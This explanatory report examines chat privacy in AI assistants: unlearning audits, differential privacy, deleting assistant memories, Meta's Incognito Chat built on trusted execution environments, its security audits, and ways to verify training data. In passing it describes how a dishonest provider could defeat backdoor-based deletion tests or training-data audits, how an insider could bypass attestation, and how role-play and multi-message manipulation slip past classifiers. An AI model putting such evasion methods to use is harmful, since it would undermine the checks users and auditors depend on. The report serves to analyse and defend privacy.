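This audit can show that a deletion method fails, but it can't prove that one works, because a better test might find traces it missed. Its experiments used image classification and Shakespeare's text, and repeating the whole process for a commercial assistant would be extremely expensive. Simpler checks can be easier to cheat. In one, users plant a hidden behaviour in the training data and check whether it disappears after deletion. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest provider can defeat this test.

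### Setting a limit before training

Differential privacy limits each record's influence on a model in advance. Its guarantee uses the same inequality as approximate unlearning but compares a model trained with a record to one trained without it. Developers achieve this by capping how much any record can change the model in each training step and adding random noise.

If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the payroll manager's chat was in the training data could never justifiably become more than 88% sure by studying the model, since e²/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.88.

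The limit weakens when one person contributes several records. Suppose the manager had five chats about the lapses and the guarantee covers one chat at a time. Removing the first chat can change the probability of any result by a factor of up to e², removing the second by another e², and so on:

e² × e² × e² × e² × e² = e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000

The five chats together therefore have an ε of 10, and the observer could become 99.995% sure. The allowance δ also grows, by a factor of about 3,400 in this example. Regular users of an assistant may have hundreds of chats, so they need a guarantee that covers everything from one person.

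*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the beginning, on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models. According to the paper, the common shortcut of applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning can create "a false sense of security" because it leaves the earlier training data unprotected. The shortcut could still protect chats used for fine-tuning. But users can learn little from a "differentially private" label without the values of ε and δ and the unit they apply to, which might be a passage, a document or a person.

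Training with differential privacy seems to make models less accurate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares VaultGemma, which was trained this way, with Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size on a score for factual accuracy. VaultGemma averaged 43.2% on questions about AI, against 51.9% for Gemma 3. On science it averaged 39.5%, against 50.4%, and did about as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Gemma 3 belongs to a newer generation, which may explain part of the gap.

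Differential privacy also isn't deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that a model can't learn unless its training records have some influence on it, whereas forgetting a record requires that record to have none. A provider that trained on temporary chats with differential privacy would reduce the harm to users but still break its promise.

### Filtering before training

Bogen and colleagues note that an engineer can search and edit a training set much like a database before training starts. Providers should therefore rely on filtering to keep off-the-record chats out of models, and treat unlearning as a fallback.

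Filtering works only if the company can still recognize the chats. Training examples often carry no record of which user they came from, so the company should mark a chat as excluded when it begins and keep that mark on every copy, including those in safety reports and user feedback. It should also filter before removing names and account numbers, because afterwards it may be unable to reliably match a chat to the person who asked to exclude it.

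If the filter lets a chat through, a company that has kept earlier versions of the model can go back to the last one that wasn't trained on that chat. This is the same idea as slicing, and it requires much less retraining if someone notices the mistake early.

### Deleting what an assistant wrote from a chat

A fact can be in both an assistant's memory and its weights. Xu, Du and colleagues describe a prototype meant to remove information from the memory and the weights of a medical question-answering model. After the prototype ran, searches of the memory found none of the target entries, but the model still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly.

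*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with persistent memory, finds that deleting a record from memory often leaves behind the summaries the assistant wrote from it. It also finds that many systems don't delete old memories at all and just make them less likely to come up.

Xu, Du and colleagues describe an audit in which testers planted random secrets in 50 chat histories to measure what remained after deletion. When the testers deleted only the original messages, they could still extract the secrets at a rate of 20% with one model and 22% with another. Rewriting the summaries after deletion roughly halved those rates. Deleting both the messages and the summaries reduced the rates to zero.

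Asking the assistant to forget is even less reliable. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems that developers can build into assistants with 135 requests to forget a fact. It compared each conversation with a copy that left out the request, so a system couldn't pass just because it had never stored the fact. To pass, a system had to stop revealing the fact even under trick questions, keep unrelated memories and still be able to learn similar facts later. No system passed on more than 1.5% of requests.

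That standard is strict because one wrong answer about an unrelated memory counts as a failure, but the systems also did badly on simpler measures. Many had no way to turn a request to forget into a deletion, and one stored "please forget this" as another message. Another deleted too much, including a street address nobody had asked it to forget. The conversations were artificial and the study didn't cover commercial assistants such as ChatGPT, so the percentages don't apply directly to those assistants.

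One remedy is to record where each memory came from. Ohrimenko's DeLLM system keeps a map of which messages the model saw before writing each reply, so that it can delete everything that followed from a message. It also shows the model only the most relevant earlier messages, because otherwise deleting one early remark could require deleting most of the conversation.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, build the same idea into encryption. Their system, Linera, encrypts every memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model saw when writing it:

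key of a summary = H(keys of all its sources, its own secret)

Here H is a function that scrambles its inputs into a new key. When a user deletes a message, the system destroys its ability to compute that message's key. Every summary, profile entry and backup derived from the message then becomes unreadable, even if nobody knows where the copies are.

The researchers tested this against an attacker who obtains all the stored files and current keys after the deletion. With ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets. When each item had its own unrelated key, the attacker still recovered 67, mostly through memories the model had written. With Linera, the attacker recovered none. The researchers also found a need for such protection in mem0, a popular open-source memory tool, which copies a memory's text into a history table when deleting it.

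Linera also destroys memories that never contained the secret, because it can't tell which details the model used. If a summary draws on f messages and users delete a share p of all messages at random, the chance that it survives is about

(1 − p)^f

If each message has a 1% chance of being deleted, a summary of 100 messages has a 37% chance of surviving, while a summary of four has a 96% chance. In the experiments, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of memories when the model summarized whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. Using fewer messages at a time also led to better answers. A provider can rebuild lost memories from the remaining messages, but must run the model again to do so.

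No system of this kind can remove a fact that other messages also reveal. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 456 invented secrets. A user states each secret at some point in a long series of conversations, and other messages hint at it. For example, one message might name a company, another its owner, and a third the owner's spouse. After the researchers deleted the direct statement and everything derived from it, a model given the remaining evidence could still work out 85–99% of the secrets. A language model then chose ten more messages to delete for each secret, but 39–76% of the secrets were still recoverable, even though deleting five well-chosen messages would always have been enough.

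Because the researchers wrote the conversations so that the hints would give the secrets away, these figures don't measure how often this happens in real life. An assistant that doesn't answer a question may still have the information in its memory. In one design, the assistant itself answered only 17–29% of the questions after the first deletion, although the evidence for more than 97% of the answers was still in its memory.

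An off-the-record mode has the same weakness. The payroll manager might discuss the memory lapses only in a temporary chat, then use ordinary chats to get directions to a memory clinic and move a meeting that clashes with the appointment. The assistant could work out the health concern from those two requests, so the manager would need to make them off the record as well.

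## Modes in which the provider cannot read the chat

A company that never has a readable copy of a chat can't train on it, show it to a reviewer or hand it over in a lawsuit. Until recently no large assistant worked this way, because a server needs the readable text of a message to answer it. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) now make it possible. These are parts of a processor built to hide their contents even from the machine's operator, so a server can process a message that the company running it can't read.

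On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode meant to prevent Meta from reading conversations with its assistant in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) contrasts it with other companies' incognito modes, in which those companies can still see the questions and answers. Incognito Chat handles only text. In August, TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reported that it might not have reached all users yet.

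### One message, followed through

Suppose the payroll manager asks about the forgotten meetings in a WhatsApp Incognito Chat. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains how such a message travels.

The phone first has to prove that it runs a genuine copy of WhatsApp without revealing whose phone it is. It does this with an anonymous credential. In a common version of the technique, the phone invents a random token t, converts it to a point H(t) on a mathematical curve, and multiplies that by a random number r. Meta multiplies the result by a secret number k, and the phone then removes r:

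r·H(t) → k·r·H(t) → k·H(t)

When the phone later presents the credential, Meta can confirm that it issued the credential. But Meta saw only the disguised version when issuing it, so it can't tell which user received it.

The phone then hides its internet address from Meta by sending an encrypted request through a relay run by another company, Fastly. Fastly can see the address but can't read the request. Meta's gateway receives the request without the address and picks a server, so Meta can't steer a particular person to a compromised one. For some features, though, the phone then contacts the chosen server directly, and Meta may see its address.

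Before sending the question, the phone checks the server through remote attestation. It sends a fresh random number, and the server's AMD processor signs a report that covers three things:

hash of the software, hash of the server's public key, the phone's random number

A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. The phone checks that the signature traces back to AMD and that the processor has recent security updates. It also checks the random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. Finally, it looks for proof that the software is in a log kept by Cloudflare, another outside company. If any check fails, the phone doesn't send the question.

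If the check passes, the phone encrypts the question so that only the software in that TEE can read it. After a similar check, that software passes the question to a language model in another TEE, then encrypts the reply for the phone. The servers store nothing, so the phone must resend the earlier messages with every new question. According to TechRepublic, closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and removes this context.

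### What attestation leaves to trust

Attestation proves which software a processor measured, but not that the software is safe. The log is supposed to make cheating discoverable. To run a version that copied chats, Meta would have to add that version's hash to the log, and researchers could then ask to inspect the program.

But a hash alone doesn't show what a program does. Meta promises to release its programs to eligible researchers, sometimes after a delay of about 90 days if they contain security fixes that aren't yet public, but it keeps its models and system prompts private. The log is also a simple list that Cloudflare maintains, without the mathematical structure that would let outsiders confirm that nobody had changed old entries.

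TechRepublic reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log in May and found that 30 were still in their initial state and ten had not been set up. These findings raise doubts about whether outsiders could check the system when Incognito Chat launched, but they don't show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

A valid report can also cover less than users expect. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar checked another private AI service. Its gateway built its code at startup, so the report couldn't identify a fixed program. The report also didn't show whether someone had added a key for remote access, and it didn't cover the language model. Bednar still considered the report much better evidence than an ordinary promise.

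Users of Incognito Chat also have to trust Meta's app, whose source code isn't public. The app handles the question before encrypting it, so an update could secretly copy the text at that point, and no check on the server would reveal it.

Web searches send some information outside the sealed system by design. When the model needs current information, it writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta doesn't link the query to the user's identity. Each prompt can produce up to five queries of at most 100 characters, which is enough for "46-year-old forgetting meetings and names early dementia or stress". That query wouldn't identify the user, but one that included the name of a small employer might.

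Users can see these queries and turn web search off, which seems wise for a sensitive chat. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026), an early legal analysis of the mode, states that Meta receives no readable text at any point, which is too strong unless the user has turned off web search.

### What the auditors found

Meta hired two security firms to examine the system in the first half of 2025. Trail of Bits published *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), and NCC Group published *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025). Both firms examined an earlier feature that summarizes WhatsApp messages, so neither audit covers Incognito Chat.

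| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks | 115 person-days |
| Problems found | 28 | 21 |
| Fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 4 | 0 |
| Not fixed | 8 | 5 |

Neither team found evidence that Meta kept users' messages after processing them, but both found flaws that a malicious insider could have used to bypass the protection.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains some of the worst flaws. The server loaded certain settings after the processor had measured its software, so an insider could have used them to add code that recorded every message, and the attestation report would still have looked valid. The report also lacked the fresh random number described above, so someone who broke into one TEE once could have reused its report on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed both problems.

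NCC Group found that Meta itself was distributing the encryption keys for the relay system, so it could have given one person a unique key and used it to recognize that person's requests. Phones now get these keys through Fastly.

The Trail of Bits audit lists six of its eight high-severity problems as fixed and two as partly fixed, though Christakis and Swire write that Meta fixed all eight. The two partly fixed problems affect how much outsiders can verify. Outsiders can't rebuild the server software from its source code to confirm that it matches what Meta runs, and Meta can't fully prove where its processors came from or that nobody has tampered with them.

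Bakos Lang and colleagues also point out that users must trust Meta not to collude with Fastly or Cloudflare. Those companies have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so the main deterrent to collusion is the damage it would do to the companies' reputations if anyone found out.

The audits are good evidence that Meta built a serious system and let outsiders examine it closely, but weaker evidence about the system today, because Meta updates the servers' base software about once a week.

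### Physical attacks

Hess and colleagues did not test physical attacks on the servers, but other researchers have shown that such attacks can work. Two projects made public in 2025, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, connected inexpensive devices between a server's processor and its memory. TEE.fail, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe in a 2026 paper, recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys that Intel machines use for attestation. Both chipmakers replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

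That answer may satisfy a business renting a protected server from a cloud company it mostly trusts, but it is less satisfying for a sealed chat, because the company the user wants to keep out has access to the building. A stolen attestation key could also make a fake server look genuine. Meta now publishes a fingerprint of each approved processor's certificate, which would help expose the use of a key known to be stolen, but outsiders still can't confirm that the processors are intact.

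Meta's white paper excludes attacks that require collusion with its hardware suppliers. But Meta's anonymous routing makes a physical attack less useful for spying on a chosen person, because the attacker wouldn't know which server that person's phone would use. They would have to compromise many servers or settle for strangers' chats. For the payroll manager, the realistic alternative is an ordinary temporary chat, which the provider can read without an attack.

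### Apple, Google and the user's own device

In June 2024, Apple announced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, to handle requests from its AI features that are too demanding for the user's device. Christakis and Swire consider its design essentially the same as Meta's. Apple makes both the processors and the software, so users have to trust Apple for both instead of trusting a separate chipmaker for the processors. Apple also publishes the software images that its servers run and gives researchers tools to test them.

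Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's AI chips in a protected environment. It was initially used for features on Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings. Gemini's temporary chats offer weaker protection, since Google keeps copies that its staff may read. Anthropic has published design principles for sealed systems, but it also keeps copies of its incognito chats.

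When a model runs on the user's own device, no provider handles the chat. The user can test this by disconnecting from the internet and seeing whether the model still answers. But the device limits the size of the model, and smaller models make more mistakes, as the test of Fence showed. Someone who can unlock the device can also read the chat, unless the app deletes it.

### Safety checks when nobody can read the chat

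Providers say they keep copies of off-the-record chats partly for safety. A short retention period gives staff time to investigate a threat, correct a classifier's mistake or notice someone splitting a harmful request across several chats. Staff can also alert the police if someone seems about to hurt another person. With a sealed chat, nobody at the company can do any of this unless the user reports the conversation.

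Christakis and Swire expect police to cite cases such as the one in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had controversially not referred the matter to the police beforehand, and families of victims have sued the company. If OpenAI had been unable to read the chats, it could not have made such a referral.

However, if safety staff can read a copy of a chat, courts, governments and thieves can obtain it too. Monitoring also affects every user, although very few are dangerous. Some people with violent or suicidal thoughts may discuss them only if nobody is watching, and the assistant could at least encourage them to get help.

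Investigators can also use location records, phone data and cloud backups. Swire has long argued that these give police more information than they had in the past, so their claims of "going dark" because of encryption are exaggerated. This is a good reason to doubt that sealed chats would cripple investigations, but the records help less with prevention, because police usually look for them only after they have a suspect.

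A sealed assistant also differs from encrypted messaging between people because the provider's own model writes half of the conversation. If Meta's model encouraged an Incognito Chat user to hurt themselves, Meta would have no record of it. WhatsApp lets users record their use of the sealed system and export a report, but this setting is off by default, so a bereaved family might have no way to find out what the assistant had said.

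Being unable to read chats could also make Meta harder to sue. Cases against chatbot companies often depend on what the company knew, so a company that monitors chats carefully creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. Christakis and Swire note that a sealed system removes much of this evidence. Plaintiffs could still argue that the company should have known its product was dangerous, but they would have to focus on how it designed and tested the model.

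### Automated checks inside the seal

Meta has chosen a middle position, in which software inside the TEE checks the conversation but doesn't report it to staff. According to Christakis and Swire, the model refuses some requests, and separate classifiers can block others. For suicide and self-harm, companies generally train their models to direct people to support. Good Morning America reported that Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters the assistant will steer users towards helpful information, then refuse to answer, and may eventually stop responding.

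Meta also tries to hide the results of these checks from itself. The amount of data passing between servers might let an observer guess that a classifier had flagged a message, so Meta designed the system to prevent this.

Automated checks will miss some dangerous requests. Christakis and Swire mention ambiguous questions, role-play and manipulation over many messages, all of which also get past classifiers in ordinary chats. Here, though, the company can't study the failures afterwards. It could still learn something if the TEE released only a weekly count of refusals, with a little random noise added to protect individuals.

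The software could also alert the police when it detects a serious threat, but false alarms make this a bad idea. Suppose, for illustration, that one chat in 100,000 contains a genuine threat, and a classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of other chats. Among 10 million chats, it would catch 90 of the 100 threats and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Human reviewers could sort through those in an ordinary service, but a sealed service would have to expose more than 100 innocent conversations for each genuine threat it caught.

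When the classifier is wrong, refusing a request or suggesting a helpline does much less harm than an automatic report. Automated checks that lead only to these responses therefore seem compatible with a sealed mode, while automatic reports don't. But Meta keeps its models and system prompts private, so outsiders can't fully check how strict the rules are. Independent testers could partly make up for this by sending the system dangerous requests and publishing its responses.

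### The Sealed Mode proposal

Christakis proposed a "Sealed Mode" in March 2026, two months before Meta's announcement. It would give people a clearly labelled option for sensitive subjects, starting with health and wellbeing, in which the system's design limits what the provider can do. Christakis describes this as a move from privacy based on promises to privacy based on constraints. The table compares the six parts of the proposal with Christakis and Swire's account of Incognito Chat.

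| Sealed Mode | Incognito Chat |
|---|---|
| No training | Meta has no readable copy to train on |
| No human review, except in narrowly defined cases and with the user's consent | Only if the user reports a message |
| Personalization stays inside the sealed system | No personalization between sessions |
| No use for advertising | Follows from the design, but Meta doesn't state it |
| Strict limits on retention | Deletion after each request |
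| Strong technical protection | TEEs, attestation and relayed routing |

Meta had a particular reason to build this, because WhatsApp already promised that the company couldn't read messages between users, but questions to Meta's assistant reached its servers in readable form. The providers of standalone assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have made no such promise, so making chats unreadable to themselves would be a new commitment. Christakis and Swire think Apple and Meta have shown that the engineering is feasible, but leave open whether other companies will follow.

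Incognito Chat is stricter about memory than the proposal, because it remembers nothing between sessions. That suits a single question about forgotten names, but not months of conversations about an illness. The phone could store memories and send the relevant ones to the TEE with each question, just as it already resends earlier messages. The assistant could then use those memories without Meta having a readable copy, though anyone who could unlock the phone might find them.

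Because Meta cannot read the chats, it also has more difficulty improving its assistant, especially finding unusual failures. Christakis and Swire suggest that it could use public, licensed or artificial data, along with conversations that users choose to report. More speculatively, it could use federated learning, in which phones calculate changes to a model and send only the combined result to the company.

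Christakis and Swire think federated learning would be compatible with the technical protection. But it would still train a model on people's chats, which would break a promise not to train on them even if nobody at Meta could read them. Christakis and Swire report that Meta's white paper rules out training on data from inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), while TechRepublic found no separate statement about training in the launch announcement. Meta should add a plain-language statement that also covers training on the user's phone.

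### Proving what a model was trained on

Most conversations with assistants still reach the provider in readable form. When they do, the provider could try to prove which data it used to train a model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed ways to do this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023).

Under this approach, the company keeps a record of its training data and code, and saves copies of the model at regular intervals. It gives an auditor hashes of these files so that it can't change them later without the auditor noticing. The auditor can then repeat part of the training and compare the result with the next saved copy. Another test needs less computation, because a model is temporarily better at predicting texts it has just learned from. If the company did train on a text between two saved copies, as it claims, the model's loss on that text should be noticeably lower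 in the second copy.

The company also has to commit to its random choices in advance. Thudi and colleagues described a trick in which a company replaces a chat in the training log with other records that have the same effect. This is harder if the committed choices fix the order of the data, because the company would need suitable substitutes in exactly the right places.

An auditor can more easily confirm that a company used the listed data than that it used nothing else. Suppose the record covers 1,000 stretches of training, and the company secretly added excluded chats to one of them. An auditor who repeats 20 stretches at random has only a 2% chance of picking that one. If the company added chats to 100 stretches, the chance of picking at least one rises to about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). But even in a stretch the auditor repeats, a single extra chat may change the model so little that the auditor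 mistakes its effect for the small numerical differences that normally occur between computers.

Cryptography can avoid the need to choose a sample. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets a company prove it carried out every training step correctly on a fixed dataset without revealing the data. For an image model with 10 million parameters, producing the proof took about 15 minutes per training step. The method is far too slow for large language models, which have thousands of times as many parameters and need a great many steps.

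A faster proof would still show only that the model was trained on a particular dataset, not that the dataset left out the payroll manager's chat. The manager could calculate the chat's hash and ask the company to prove that no record in the dataset has that hash. But changing a single comma produces a different hash, so the company could pass this test even if it had trained the model on a lightly edited copy or a summary.

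The company could also start from an older model that was already trained on the chat, or use the chat to train a reward model that influenced the assistant. To rule out both, an auditor would have to trace every dataset and earlier model back to its source, including the servers where the company first received the chat.
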